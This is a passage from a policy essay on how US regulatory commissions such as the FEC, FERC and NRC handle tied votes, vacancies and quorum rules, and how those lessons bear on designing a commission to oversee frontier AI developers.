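Ellen Weintraub, then a Democratic commissioner, told Congress in 2019 that the advantage "always falls to those who want to do less". NationofChange's *Federal Election Commission lays bare internal conflicts and challenges* (2019) quotes her as adding that the commission could not find four votes for rules addressing changes in campaign finance since *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court's 2010 decision that allowed corporations and unions to spend freely on elections. Ravel calculated that groups that did not disclose their donors spent more than $800 million on federal elections after that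 decision. She also accused the three Republicans of demanding more proof at the reason-to-believe stage than the law requires, which prevented the investigations that might have produced that proof.

Some of the critics' evidence is weaker. Ravel emphasizes that penalties in these cases fell from more than $5.5 million in 2006 to about $595,000 in 2016. The Congressional Research Service notes that the mid-2000s peak probably came from large penalties against a few organizations, and that lower penalties could also reflect better compliance.

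Defenders of the four-vote rule argue mainly that it stops either party from using the commission against the other. *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees* (Greenwood, 2026) reported in November 2026 that ten former Republican commissioners had repeated this argument in a letter. They were asking the Senate to fill vacant seats because the commission had lacked a quorum for more than a year and a half. Cooksey (2023), in *Written Testimony of Sean J. Cooksey*, made a related case for caution, arguing that the commission exists solely to regulate political speech, which the Constitution protects. On this view, the government is often right not to act when the commissioners tie.

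Republican commissioners also argued that deadlock was less common than critics claimed. In 2016 they reported bipartisan agreement in 86% of the 394 votes taken so far that year. Ravel replied that the 394 included 20 approvals of meeting minutes, dozens of personnel decisions and more than 50 routine matters about fines for late reports. Her objection is sound, because commissioners who agree on minutes may still deadlock on contested cases.

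The main defense of the four-vote requirement is hard to test, because a commissioner who knows that a partisan prosecution cannot get four votes has little reason to propose one. But the deadlocked cases show what the commissioners disagreed about. In every enforcement deadlock that the Congressional Research Service found between July 2008 and June 2009, the Democrats voted for more enforcement and the Republicans for less. The accused included the Democratic donor George Soros and a state Democratic committee, as well as the campaigns of the Republicans Mitt Romney and Lindsey Graham. In a case that ended in 2012, three Republican commissioners voted against investigating a union accused of coercing its staff to help a Democratic candidate for Congress.

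These ties look more like a disagreement about how far campaign law should reach than like each party protecting its friends. That fits poorly with the critics' charge of simple partisanship. It also fits poorly with the defenders' case for the rule, because most of what the rule blocked that year does not look like one party's attack on the other. The result would be hard to call capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, since the commissioners may sincerely believe that the law restricts too much speech, but three commissioners with that belief can weaken enforcement as much as three captured ones.

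### Polarization or the voting rule

The four-vote rule has been in force since 1976, so it cannot by itself explain why deadlocks became more common. Potter and Ravel write that deadlocks were relatively infrequent for the first thirty years. Potter, who served from 1991 to 1995, could recall only one on an enforcement matter.

In *The Toothless Tiger*, Sebold studied 3,761 enforcement decisions from December 2002 to December 2020, grouped by which commissioners were in office. With all six seats filled, the commission failed to reach four votes in about 5% of decisions or less between 2002 and 2005, about 15% between 2008 and early 2013, and 28% between late 2013 and early 2017. The four-vote rule and the number of members were the same in all three periods, so the increase must have come from a change in the members or the cases.

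The timing suggests that new commissioners contributed to the increase. Most of a new set took office in mid-2008, and Holman and Winchester's rate rose from under 1% in 2007 to 10% in 2008 and about 16% in 2009. These increases came before *Citizens United* brought the commission many difficult cases about nonprofits, although those cases may have contributed to the later increase. However, about 13% of votes on advisory opinions split between 2003 and 2007, compared with only 1% of enforcement votes. Commissioners may have already disagreed about what the law meant, but voted on so many routine enforcement matters that the disagreement didn't show in the enforcement figures.

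Vacancies complicate the comparison. Sebold estimates that the commission reaches agreement in 70% of decisions with four members in office, 80% with five and 90% with six. But that estimate is based on only fourteen groups of commissioners, three of which had too few members to decide anything. The smaller commissions also came mostly in later years, when agreement was already declining.

Still, a vacancy makes four votes harder to find. Only four commissioners were in office from February 2018 to August 2019, so a single objection could block a decision. According to Cooksey and colleagues' figures, 85% of the cases discussed in the last five months of that period had at least one split vote, compared with 60% in 2022, when there were five or six commissioners. Deadlock rates for 2018 and 2019 therefore overstate how much of the problem was polarization.

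Polarization affects how often commissioners disagree, and the commission's structure determines what happens when they do. The even number of seats and the limit of three per party seem to matter more than the four-vote threshold. Of the 24 enforcement deadlocks that the Congressional Research Service counted in 2008–2009, 17 were ties, which would also have failed under a rule requiring only a majority of the votes cast. Such a rule could have changed at most the other seven.

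Better evidence would come from comparing the FEC with state election agencies that have an odd number of members, over the same years and for similar complaints. Ravel roughly compares the FEC with California's five-member Fair Political Practices Commission, which collected nearly $900,000 in penalties in 2016, more than the FEC collected nationwide. But the two agencies enforce different laws, so the difference in penalties is weak evidence of the effect of having five seats rather than six. A researcher could also test for polarization by checking whether commissioners appointed before 2008 voted differently from those appointed afterward on the same type of case.

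Even perfect voting data would miss some of the rule's effects. The Congressional Research Service found no deadlocks on new rules in 2008–2009, but suggested that commissioners may have postponed votes until they had enough support. Voting data also count compromises as agreement. Ravel reports that commissioners who wanted to hold violators fully accountable sometimes accepted a minor finding or a much smaller penalty because they could not get a fourth vote for more.

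### When complainants go to court

The law lets a complainant sue the commission in federal court if it dismisses the complaint or does not act on it within 120 days. A judge who finds the dismissal or delay contrary to law can order the commission to correct it within 30 days. If the commission does not comply, the complainant can sue the alleged violator directly.

A court normally reviews an agency's reasons, but a deadlocked commission has no majority to give any. This problem arose in *Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (1987). Three commissioners found reason to believe that the Republican campaign committee had broken the law, two disagreed and one abstained. The commission dismissed the complaint for lack of a fourth vote, and none of the commissioners gave a reason. The appeals court held that judges could review such a dismissal and that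 the commissioners who blocked the case needed to explain why. Courts have since treated the blocking commissioners' explanation as the agency's own. Three members can therefore both stop a case and supply the legal position that a court reviews.

Courts have sometimes ruled against the commission. In September 2016 a federal judge ruled that it had acted contrary to law when it dismissed complaints against Americans for Job Security and the American Action Network. The general counsel had calculated that about 77% and 63% of the groups' spending, respectively, went to federal campaigns over the periods examined. The judge gave the commission 30 days to comply, but Ravel writes that it did not.

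Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a watchdog group, challenged the dismissal of a complaint against a nonprofit called the Commission on Hope, Growth and Opportunity. The three commissioners who had blocked the case explained that the nonprofit was defunct and had no money, and that time was running out. In 2018 the federal appeals court in Washington held that this was a judgment about how to use the agency's resources, which courts could not review. In 2021 the same court applied that principle to commissioners who had relied mainly on legal arguments and mentioned resources only briefly. Under these rulings, three commissioners could protect a dismissal from court review by adding a sentence about priorities.

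The four-vote rule also applies when the commission is sued, which sometimes helps the members who want more enforcement. According to Moore (2025), the commission needs four votes to defend lawsuits over dismissals and inaction, so three commissioners who disagreed with a dismissal can leave it undefended. The commission also needs four votes to appeal when it loses, and it told Congress in 2019 that it had not once reached four votes to appeal in the previous decade.

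### The proposal for five members

Reformers have repeatedly proposed an odd number of commissioners. Senators Russ Feingold and John McCain introduced a bill to restructure the agency in 2009, citing deadlocks among other problems. A later House bill, H.R. 2931, would have created a five-member commission and given its chair stronger enforcement powers. Roll Call's *Democrats rap FEC gridlock that Republicans say is a feature* (2023) reports that Democrats on the House committee overseeing the commission were again calling for changes to its membership.

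The usual objection to a five-seat commission is that it would let one party control enforcement. According to one analysis quoted by the Congressional Research Service, some people would view every commission action as illegitimate without the bipartisan design. The danger is greatest if one party can hold three of the five seats and three votes are enough to act. A president's appointees could then investigate the other party's candidates during an election, and a powerful chair could choose which cases to pursue.

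Sebold also argues that a smaller commission would make matters worse. She calculates that Republicans held more seats than Democrats for 71% of the days she studied, and credits the four-vote rule with preventing one-party control. That figure overstates the imbalance because it counts Steven Walther as neutral. He called himself an independent but often voted with the Democrats. Sebold also finds that commissioners agree less often when there are fewer of them, but the commission she studied always needed four votes, so her finding doesn't show what would happen if five members needed only three.

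A five-member commission could avoid one-party control by limiting each party to two seats and reserving the fifth for someone unaffiliated. That person would decide whenever the parties disagreed, so theirs would be the most important appointment. This would prevent ties when all five seats were filled, but a president could still gain control by appointing a loyal "independent".

The objection is weaker for an AI commission, because its members would regulate companies rather than the parties that chose them. There would be less reason to give each party a veto, but still some, since a president could use a regulator to punish a developer for opposing the administration or to favor one owned by an ally.

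## What happens after a tie: default outcomes and ways to break a deadlock

When FEC commissioners tie over a complaint, the case usually ends without a penalty. At other commissions, a tie can let an action go ahead, because the default outcome depends on the law and on who asked for the decision. In 2021, a 2–2 split at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) put a new rule into force for an electricity market covering thirteen states. In 2011, a 2–2 split at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) should have kept a license application pending under the agency's own procedures, but the review stopped anyway.

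### The FERC tie that put a new rule into force

FERC regulates wholesale electricity prices, which by law must be "just and reasonable". It has five seats and decides by a majority of the members present, so a vote can tie when four are present. FERC oversees PJM Interconnection, a nonprofit that manages the grid for about fifty million people in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. PJM runs auctions in which power plant owners offer to have their plants available three years later. It accepts the cheapest offers first until it has enough capacity to meet forecast demand, then pays every accepted plant the highest price it accepted.

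A company that buys more capacity than it sells could push that price down by offering its own plants below cost. PJM's minimum offer price rule guarded against this by raising suspiciously low offers to a competitive level. In December 2019, FERC voted 2–1 to make PJM apply the rule to any plant that received a state subsidy or was eligible for one. PJM came to think this went too far. If the rule priced a subsidized plant out of the auction, consumers in that state paid for both the subsidy and the capacity that replaced the plant.

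In July 2021 PJM filed a narrower rule that would let subsidized wind farms and nuclear plants compete without the threat of PJM raising their bids, as Utility Dive explained. PJM filed under section 205 of the Federal Power Act, which lets a utility change its own rates on sixty days' notice unless FERC acts to stop it. The four commissioners then in office split evenly over whether the change was lawful. FERC's *Notice of Filing Taking Effect by Operation of Law* (2021) announced on September 29 that the new rule was in force. The chair, Richard Glick, had cast the only vote against the old rule in 2019, and RTO Insider reported that he said "good riddance" to it.

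It had taken two votes out of three to impose the 2019 rule, but only two out of four to remove it. Section 206 of the same act covers changes that FERC or a complainant initiates. They must show that the existing rate is unlawful, and FERC needs a majority to replace it, so a tie would have left the 2019 rule in place. The same 2–2 split could therefore have kept or removed the rule, depending on who started the case.

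This is not an obvious example of capture, because power companies were on both sides. Owners of subsidized plants gained from the change, while a trade association of competitive power suppliers opposed it.

### Holding someone responsible for inaction

Before 2018, a company or customer harmed by such a tie had no remedy in court. FERC's members deadlocked over the results of a 2014 capacity auction in New England. According to Public Citizen, which challenged the results, two members wanted a hearing on whether the higher rates were lawful and two wanted to dismiss the challenge. The rates took effect, and the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (2016), then dismissed Public Citizen's lawsuit for lack of jurisdiction. The court held that the deadlocked commission had not issued an order that judges could review. It also held that FERC had not unlawfully failed to act,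 because the statute did not require it to act on a utility's filing.

Congress closed the gap in 2018 with section 205(g). If a filing takes effect because the commissioners split two to two, or because FERC lacks a quorum, the law now treats the inaction as an order accepting the filing. Every commissioner must add a written explanation to the record. Opponents can ask FERC to reconsider, and go to court if it does not act on the request within thirty days.

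The PJM tie produced the first ruling under this law. Two associations of power producers argued that a split commission has no reasons of its own, so a court would always have to find its inaction arbitrary. Judge Roth, writing for the federal appeals court in Philadelphia in 2023, replied that this would make judicial review a mechanical exercise with one possible outcome. The court applied its usual deferential standard, which requires a reasoned explanation and substantial evidence from the agency. It looked for that explanation mainly in the 86-page joint statement of the two commissioners who supported PJM's rule, and upheld the result.

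Section 205(g) makes commissioners explain their positions, which is better than leaving a deadlock unexplained. But under deferential review, a court decides only whether a position is reasonable, and on a disputed policy question it may find both sides of a split commission reasonable. If the statute had made rejection the default, the court might well have upheld the two opponents' explanations too. The court also left open whether it could rely on one commissioner's views when FERC has no quorum.

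### The Yucca Mountain tie

In June 2008 the Department of Energy applied to the NRC for permission to build a repository for the country's nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain, Nevada. The law gave the NRC three years to decide. The Obama administration opposed the project, and in March 2010 the department moved to withdraw the application. The NRC's Atomic Safety and Licensing Board refused because it read the law as requiring a decision on the application's merits.

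The commissioners then had to decide whether to overturn the board. One of the five recused himself. The other four had all voted by the end of October 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Closing Yucca Mountain* (Garvey 2012). Under the NRC's *Resolution of 2-2 Vote* (2011), a tie denies review of a licensing board's decision, so it seems the board's refusal should have stood and the application should have moved forward.

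Gregory Jaczko, the NRC's chairman, treated the votes as preliminary until a majority agreed on a final order, so in his view the tie neither upheld nor reversed the board's decision. His colleague William Ostendorff concluded that a tie upheld it. The NRC's inspector general later found that the written procedures did not cover the period between the members' initial votes and the formal vote that makes a result official. A case could therefore remain at that stage indefinitely, and this one did so for more than ten months.

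Jaczko had meanwhile told the staff to start closing down their review, citing the agency's budget request for the coming year as his authority. Two commissioners objected that the request allowed closure only after the application had been withdrawn or suspended. The inspector general concluded that Jaczko had acted within his budget powers but had not been forthcoming with all his colleagues.

In September 2011, the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2011) finally announced that the commissioners were evenly divided. The same order directed the board to finish its work by the end of the month, and the board suspended the proceeding on September 30. Cornelius Milmoe (2011), in *NRC terminates Yucca Mountain proceeding*, found the order confusing because the commissioners lacked the votes to end the case, yet the board had to end it. Milmoe advocated for the nuclear industry, but the contradiction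 is clear from the order itself.

Two years later, in *In re Aiken County* (2013), the D.C. Circuit granted a writ ordering the NRC to "promptly continue with the legally mandated licensing process" (quoted in NRC, 2013). In November 2013 the NRC directed its staff to complete their safety report on the repository.

Congress also contributed to the delay by approving a budget that paid only for closing the review. The side that wanted to stop got its way for years, even though the official default favored continuing. FERC's default was much harder to evade because the statute fixed the date PJM's rule took effect. The NRC's default depended on the commission issuing an order, which its chairman thought needed a majority.

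Under the NRC's general rule, a tie denies whatever request is before the commission. Whether this protects the public depends on the request. A tie keeps a reactor from running if a company wants a full-power operating license, but it also blocks stricter safeguards if the staff want them. The watchdog group Project on Government Oversight describes two such votes within two weeks in *NRC Stalemates on Security Improvements Highlight Need for Obama to Appoint New Commissioners*. One tie rejected a proposal to tell the public more about security inspections at nuclear plants, and the other rejected a more realistic standard for the threats that plants must prepare for.

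### Why one side may want a deadlock

Members bargain with the default outcome in mind, meaning what happens if they reach no deal. Suppose two blocs on a commission must agree on how many weeks of safety testing to require. The lenient bloc prefers two weeks and the strict bloc prefers eight. Each bloc likes a number less the further it is from its preference, and accepts a proposal only if it is at least as good as the default.

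| Default outcome | Lenient bloc accepts | Strict bloc accepts | Possible agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No testing | 0 to 4 weeks | 0 to 16 weeks | Up to 4 weeks |
| 2 weeks | Only 2 weeks | 2 to 14 weeks | None that changes the default |
| 5 weeks | 0 to 5 weeks | 5 to 11 weeks | None that changes the default |
| 12 weeks | 0 to 12 weeks | 4 to 12 weeks | 4 to 12 weeks |
| Coin toss between 2 and 8 weeks | 0 to 5 weeks | 5 to 11 weeks | 5 weeks |

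If the default is two weeks, the lenient bloc already has what it wants and will refuse every offer. This is strategic deadlock, in which members withhold their votes because they prefer the default to any deal the other side would accept. At FERC, the two commissioners who liked PJM's filing did not need to offer the other two anything.

A default that both sides dislike gives them a reason to agree, but it can still favor one side. If the default is no testing, any deal will set at most four weeks of testing, because the strict bloc has more to lose from failing to agree. A default of twelve weeks gives the strict bloc the advantage. The coin toss is more balanced. It would leave each bloc an average of three weeks from its preferred number, so both can accept five weeks. If they dislike risk, they will accept a wider range around five.

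Nancy Nord, a former Republican member of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, described something similar in a 2012 article for the Cato Institute. In 2008, when the commission had only two members, Nord and a Democrat, Congress ordered it to issue many new rules on a very short timetable. A deadlock would have left both members in breach of their duties. They found enough common ground to issue more than 25 rules and other significant actions in nine months.

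In late 2011 the commission again had equal numbers from each party, this time with four members. They reached some unanimous decisions but generally put off the contentious ones. This is only Nord's recollection, made while arguing for replacing the commission with a single administrator, so it can't establish what caused the difference. But it is consistent with the table, since members have less reason to settle an issue when they can postpone it with few consequences.

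### Deadlines with an automatic result

FERC's sixty-day limit guarantees an answer, and an AI commission could put the same kind of limit on the thirty-day review that Hassabis proposed. If a model were then cleared automatically unless the commission objected, its developer would need only enough friendly members to prevent a majority against it. That would take three members on a full five-member commission, two if one seat were empty, and none if the commission lacked a quorum.

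Automatic refusal would deny developers that advantage, but any long vacancy would then block new releases, and Congress or the president might not tolerate that for long.

Under automatic clearance, a developer that chooses its own filing date can also improve its chances by waiting until a seat is vacant or the staff are busy. The commission could pause the deadline whenever a submission was incomplete, but a chair who wanted to avoid a vote could then keep asking for more information. A better safeguard might be to let a small number of members extend the deadline once, for a fixed period and with written reasons.

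### Letting the staff's decision stand

Another way to end a deadlock is to let the staff decide first and require a majority of commissioners to overrule them. The NRC does this with licensing board decisions. The Election Assistance Commission, which maintains a national voter registration form, reached the same result in a dispute with Arizona.

Arizona wanted the form's instructions to include the state's new requirement for proof of citizenship. The commission's executive director refused by letter in March 2006, reasoning that federal law required states to accept the form as it was. In July the four commissioners split 2–2 along party lines on the change. It needed three votes, so the refusal stood. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that Arizona could not add the requirement without the commission's approval, but it ignored the director's letter.

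Jennifer Nou (2014), in *Sub-Regulating Elections*, argues that judges should pay attention to such letters. Courts usually defer more to officials who answer to voters or the president. But when those officials deadlock for partisan reasons, Nou would have judges give some weight to the views of staff, who are better insulated from politics. Nou calls this a second-best solution, and the staff's view would not bind the court or overrule the commissioners.

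A rule that the staff's decision stands after a tie would go further. At the FEC, it would have let the general counsel pursue the Commission on Hope, Growth and Opportunity over its registration and advertisement labels, since no majority voted against doing so. Commissioners who disagreed with the staff would then need a majority to stop the staff, and those who agreed could refuse to compromise.

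The risk is that control of the staff becomes more valuable. Chairs already direct the staff at most commissions, so a chair who could also choose the official making the initial decision could in effect decide every tied vote. The device works best if that official has a fixed term and a majority of the commission, or members from both parties, must approve the appointment. It also needs expert staff. Many of the people able to test frontier AI models work for the developers, so a staff decision may rest heavily on what the developer chose to tell the staff.

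### Sending the decision to someone outside

If someone outside the body breaks ties, its designers don't have to choose a default outcome in advance. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission splits 2–2 on a license to export nuclear material or equipment, the application goes to the president. This makes sense for exports, which involve foreign policy as well as safety.

Letting the president break ties would be riskier for decisions about particular AI companies. Commissioners who expected the president to agree with them could deadlock on purpose, and companies would have a strong reason to lobby the White House. The president would also be deciding the cases that divided the commission, where an independent judgment would be most useful.

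A court or an expert panel would be less exposed to that pressure. But commissioners can often guess how a court or panel will rule, and the side that expects to win has the same reason to deadlock. An outside tiebreaker encourages agreement most when neither side can confidently predict the outcome.

### A simple majority after a delay

Vollmer's proposal in The Hill would require four votes to pass a measure at the Securities and Exchange Commission, but would let a majority without the fourth vote pass it after about a year. Vollmer expected the majority to weigh that delay against the changes needed to win a fourth vote sooner.

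How much the majority would concede depends on whether it expects to remain the majority. Suppose its preferred rule is worth 100 points if the commission adopts it now, a year's delay would cost a share d of that value, and the probability of still having three votes after a year is q. If we ignore other costs, waiting is worth

100 × q × (1 − d).

With d = 0.1 and q = 0.9, waiting is worth 81 points to the majority, so it will reject any compromise worth less. If a presidential election lowers q to 0.4, waiting is worth only 36, and the minority can demand much more. The proposal would therefore encourage compromise more late in a presidential term than early. The minority would also gain by delaying votes until an election was near.

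Nord describes how the Consumer Product Safety Commission deadlocked 2–2 on a proposal, then revived it after a vacancy gave Democrats a 2–1 majority. The Democrats no longer needed to compromise, and by Nord's account they made no effort to address the objections that had caused the deadlock. Under Vollmer's rule, a majority confident of keeping its votes might likewise wait out the year without changing its proposal.

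The proposal also doesn't resolve true ties. A measure that splits the commission two to two has no simple majority now, and won't have one in a year unless someone changes their mind or the membership changes. Vollmer's proposal suits a five-member commission that deadlocks because its voting threshold is high, but it would not have helped FERC in 2021 or the NRC in 2011.

### Three redistricting commissions

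State redistricting commissions provide some evidence on what happens when a decision needs support from each party. States redraw their electoral districts after the census every ten years. They usually cannot keep the old map, because people move and districts must have roughly equal populations. A commission that cannot agree therefore needs a fallback that produces a new map.

California's constitution gives its redistricting commission fourteen members: five Democrats, five Republicans and four people from neither party. A final map needs nine votes, with at least three from each group. If the commission fails, the state supreme court appoints experts, known as special masters, to draw the lines. This has not been necessary. In 2011 the commission approved its congressional map 12–2 and its state legislative maps 13–1, and in 2021 it approved all its maps unanimously. Even so, in November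 2025 voters replaced the congressional map with one the legislature had proposed.

Michigan's redistricting commission has four Democrats, four Republicans and five unaffiliated members. The state constitution requires a majority that includes at least two members from each group to adopt a map. If no map gets that support, each commissioner may submit one, and all of them rank the submissions. With thirteen maps, a commissioner's first choice receives thirteen points and the last choice receives one. The map with the most points wins, but only if enough commissioners from outside its sponsor's group rank it in the top half. If no map qualifies, the secretary of state picks one at random.

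Michigan's commissioners did not need the rankings or the lottery when they adopted their maps in December 2021. The congressional map passed 8–5 with two Democrats and two Republicans in favor, the minimum required from each party. An unpredictable fallback may have encouraged that agreement, as the coin toss does in the example above, though the votes alone don't prove it. Agreement also did not guarantee lawful maps. In 2023 a federal court found that thirteen state legislative districts in and around Detroit were unconstitutional because of how the commission had used race to draw them.

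Virginia's redistricting commission failed to agree on new maps in 2021. It had eight legislators and eight citizens, with the parties equally represented in both groups, and a map needed at least six votes from each group. In October the members split 8–8 over which draft legislative maps to use as a starting point, and three Democratic citizen members walked out. The commission could not agree on a congressional map either, so the Virginia Supreme Court took over, as the state constitution required. The court appointed one special master from the Democrats' nominees and one from the Republicans', and in December it adopted the maps they drew together.

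The voting rules alone don't explain why Virginia failed and Michigan succeeded. In Michigan, three of a party's four commissioners could block a map. In Virginia, either three of a party's four legislators or three of its four citizen members could block one. Virginia gave each party two ways to block a map, but neither state let a party pass one alone.

The members were different, though. Virginia's legislators were helping to draw districts for their own chambers, and its citizen members came from lists that party leaders had compiled. California and Michigan exclude current politicians and use lotteries to choose many or all of their members. Both have unaffiliated members, who can look for a map that some people in each party will accept. Three commissions are too few to separate these explanations, but they suggest that requiring votes from both parties is less likely to cause deadlock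 when members have little to gain from a deadlock.

It is hard to tell whether Virginia's deadlock was strategic. Before voters approved the commission in 2020, some Democrats warned that the state supreme court would favor Republicans, because the legislature elects its justices. If both parties had believed this, Republicans would have had more reason to hold out. But Democrats led the walkout, and the court relied on experts from both sides. The members may have misjudged the default, or distrusted each other too much to bargain. Either would be a problem for a designer who relies on an unattractive default to produce agreement, because such a default works only if members can see what they stand to lose.

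## Vacant seats, quorums and the President's power to dismiss members

FERC tied in 2021 because one of its five seats was empty. With more vacancies, a commission may be unable to decide anything. Since June 2026, presidents have been able to create vacancies at most commissions by dismissing members. The damage depends largely on the quorum rule. A president can shut down a commission that has a strict rule, or run one that has a loose rule through a single loyal member.

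### Three kinds of quorum

Bednar and Phillips collected the quorum and voting rules of 76 federal commissions from their statutes, regulations and bylaws. They found three main kinds of quorum:

- **Fixed quorum:** a set number of members, or a majority of all the seats the law creates. A five-seat commission typically needs three members, however many seats are empty.
- **Majority of those in office:** a number that falls as seats empty. A five-seat commission needs two members when three are in office, and one when only one is left.
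- **Unspecified majority:** "a majority", with no indication of whether empty seats count. Corporate law would count them, but in 1980 a federal appeals court counted only the sitting members of the Interstate Commerce Commission.

| Quorum rule | Commissions where Congress set the rule | Commissions where the statute has no rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed quorum | 28 | 6 |
| Majority of those in office | 4 | 9 |
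| Unspecified majority | 8 | 6 |
| Mixed rule | 1 | 2 |
| No rule found | – | 12 |
| Total | 41 | 35 |

When Congress chose a rule, it usually chose a fixed quorum. Commissions that wrote their own rules more often counted only the members in office. Bednar and Phillips think Congress wants several members to deliberate, while commissions want to keep working. They want courts to apply corporate law's fixed quorum when a statute doesn't set one, but appeals courts have generally let commissions decide. In 1996 the D.C. Circuit upheld a Securities and Exchange Commission rule that makes the remaining members a quorum when fewer than three are in office.

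A voting rule can also have the same effect as a quorum rule. The Election Assistance Commission has no quorum rule, but it needs three votes to act, so it can't act with only two members. Commissions don't always publish their voting rules. Of the 54 commissions whose statutes set no voting rule, 19 have adopted a majority of those present, and Bednar and Phillips could find no formal rule for 29. Without a published rule, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a commission with vacant seats acted lawfully.

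### Fifteen commissions without a quorum

Bednar and Phillips list fifteen commissions that lacked a quorum for at least a month between January and early October 2025, including the FEC, the Federal Communications Commission, the National Labor Relations Board and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Eight lost their quorum when the President dismissed a member, three when a member resigned and three when a member's term ended. The fifteenth, an association meant to license insurance agents across state lines, has never had enough members to begin work.

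Three of the fifteen bodies had already lacked a quorum under earlier presidents, including a tax oversight board that lost its quorum in 2013. But dismissals can disable a working commission quickly. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission needs three members for a quorum and had four in January 2025, until President Trump dismissed two. At three other bodies, including the US Institute of Peace, he dismissed members as part of a plan to eliminate the agency.

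The Merit Systems Protection Board, which had spent five years without a quorum before 2022, lost its quorum again in March 2025, after one of its three members retired and the President dismissed another. At the time, the administration was dismissing thousands of federal employees, whose appeals the board would normally hear. As before, the default outcome favored the government as employer. The case shows how someone who benefits from a default can bring it about without winning a vote, though the timing doesn't prove that the President dismissed the member to get that outcome.

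Vacancies on commissions also last a long time. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act lets the president appoint an acting head of a single-director agency, but it excludes most commissioners. Presidents take longer to nominate commissioners than to nominate the heads of other agencies, and those nominations fail more often. Senators from the other party often withhold support until the president also nominates someone they want. The Constitution lets presidents fill seats temporarily while the Senate is in recess, but the Senate has not given them the opportunity since 2012.

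### The FEC from six members to two

The FEC lost four members in 2025. Sean Cooksey resigned in January, and President Trump dismissed Ellen Weintraub soon afterward. Allen Dickerson's departure on April 30 left three members, one short of the quorum needed for almost any important decision. Trey Trainor left in October, leaving two members, both Democrats. The immediate cause of the lost quorum was a resignation, as Bednar and Phillips write, but the commission would have had four members until October if Weintraub had stayed.

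For more than nineteen months, including most of the midterm campaign, the Federal Election Commission could not open an investigation or penalize anyone. By December 2026, more than 300 enforcement matters were waiting, according to *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*, a statement the political reform group Issue One issued before a Senate vote on new members. The commission has five years to pursue a violation and lost almost a third of that time, so some older cases may expire without a vote.

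Complainants may be able to get around the FEC's shutdown by suing over its inaction and, if it does not comply with a ruling against it, suing the alleged violator directly. Employees waiting for the Merit Systems Protection Board had no such option. But relying on these lawsuits leaves enforcement to people who can pay for both and build the case without the FEC's investigators.

The President nominated two Republican lawyers, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson. Former Republican commissioners urged the Senate to act, warning in a letter that Democrats could thwart the nominees "indefinitely", Greenwood reported. The Senate Rules Committee approved both on a party-line vote on December 1, according to *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026). The full Senate was due to vote on more than 100 nominees on the evening of December 7, according to *FEC on the Cusp of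 Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026).

Adding two members to the remaining two would restore the quorum, but every decision that requires four votes would then have to be unanimous. With five members, a case can go ahead over one objection, and with six, over two.

The next table shows how this affects capture, again assuming, for illustration, that each member has a 30% chance of being captured. It compares the FEC's rule with that of a five-seat commission that counts only the members in office and decides by majority.

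| Members in office | Four votes: forcing | Four votes: blocking | Majority in office: forcing | Majority in office: blocking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 7.0% | 25.6% | – | – |
| 5 | 3.1% | 47.2% | 16.3% | 16.3% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 76.0% | 8.4% | 34.8% |
| 3 | No decision possible | No decision possible | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| 2 | No decision possible | No decision possible | 9.0% | 51.0% |
| 1 | No decision possible | No decision possible | 30.0% | 30.0% |

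With a fixed threshold, each vacancy makes blocking easier, until the commission cannot act at all. Two vacancies at the FEC roughly triple the chance that captured members can block a measure. Actual commissioners might do better than this suggests, since Sebold roughly estimates that the FEC still agrees on most decisions with four members in office.

The flexible rule never stops the commission from acting, but when only one member remains, it gives no more protection than a single director would. The table also assumes that vacancies occur at random, but a president who chooses whom to dismiss can keep the most compliant member.

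### A commission with one member

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the derivatives regulator, began 2025 with five members. Four soon left, all by resignation. Bednar and Phillips infer that the former chair did not want to stay on as an ordinary member and that two Democrats preferred academia to serving in the minority. A Republican left to run the Blockchain Association, a cryptocurrency lobbying group.

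The FEC could do almost nothing with three members, whereas the CFTC kept operating with one because its statute lets the remaining commissioners exercise all the agency's powers despite vacancies. The CFTC had worked as a single-administrator agency for more than a year when Joseph Kelliher, a former FERC chairman, wrote *Implications of Trump v. Slaughter* for Notice & Comment.

With only one member, the CFTC avoided gridlock but lost the deliberation that is the point of a commission. A lone member has no colleague to persuade, or to publish a dissent that alerts outsiders to a bad decision. An industry that wants a favor has to win over only one person. This removes one of the usual obstacles to capture, but it doesn't show that the CFTC's decisions favored the industry.

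The National Credit Union Administration was in a similar position in April 2025, after the President dismissed all but one of its board members. The agency said that a single member could be a quorum when the other seats were vacant.

Kelliher expects future presidents to treat the two kinds of commission differently. Where one member is enough for a quorum, a new president can dismiss everyone from the other party and rely on a single ally. Where the quorum is fixed, a president who needs the commission may keep some opponents in office, although the threat of dismissal could make them more accommodating. A president who dislikes the commission's work can dismiss enough members to stop it. An outgoing president could also dismiss the other party's members, leaving the successor to choose between a hostile commission and one without a quorum.

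Bednar and Phillips similarly argue that a fixed quorum may discourage dismissals, because presidents need a quorum to carry out their own plans. That protection works only when the president wants the agency to act. A president who does not could dismiss enough members to leave it without a quorum, which would benefit an AI developer facing an unwelcome safety order.

### What the Supreme Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter*

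The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection and competition law. Its statute allowed the president to dismiss its five members only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and a district court ordered that she be reinstated. The Supreme Court suspended that order and took the case.

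On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the law barring the President from dismissing Federal Trade Commission members without cause was unconstitutional. The decision overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, which had upheld the same provision in 1935.

Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives "the executive power" to the President alone, and that the President must be able to dismiss officers who use that power on the President's behalf. He found support in the 1789 congressional debate over the first executive departments and in *Myers v. United States* (1926), in which the Court let a president dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent.

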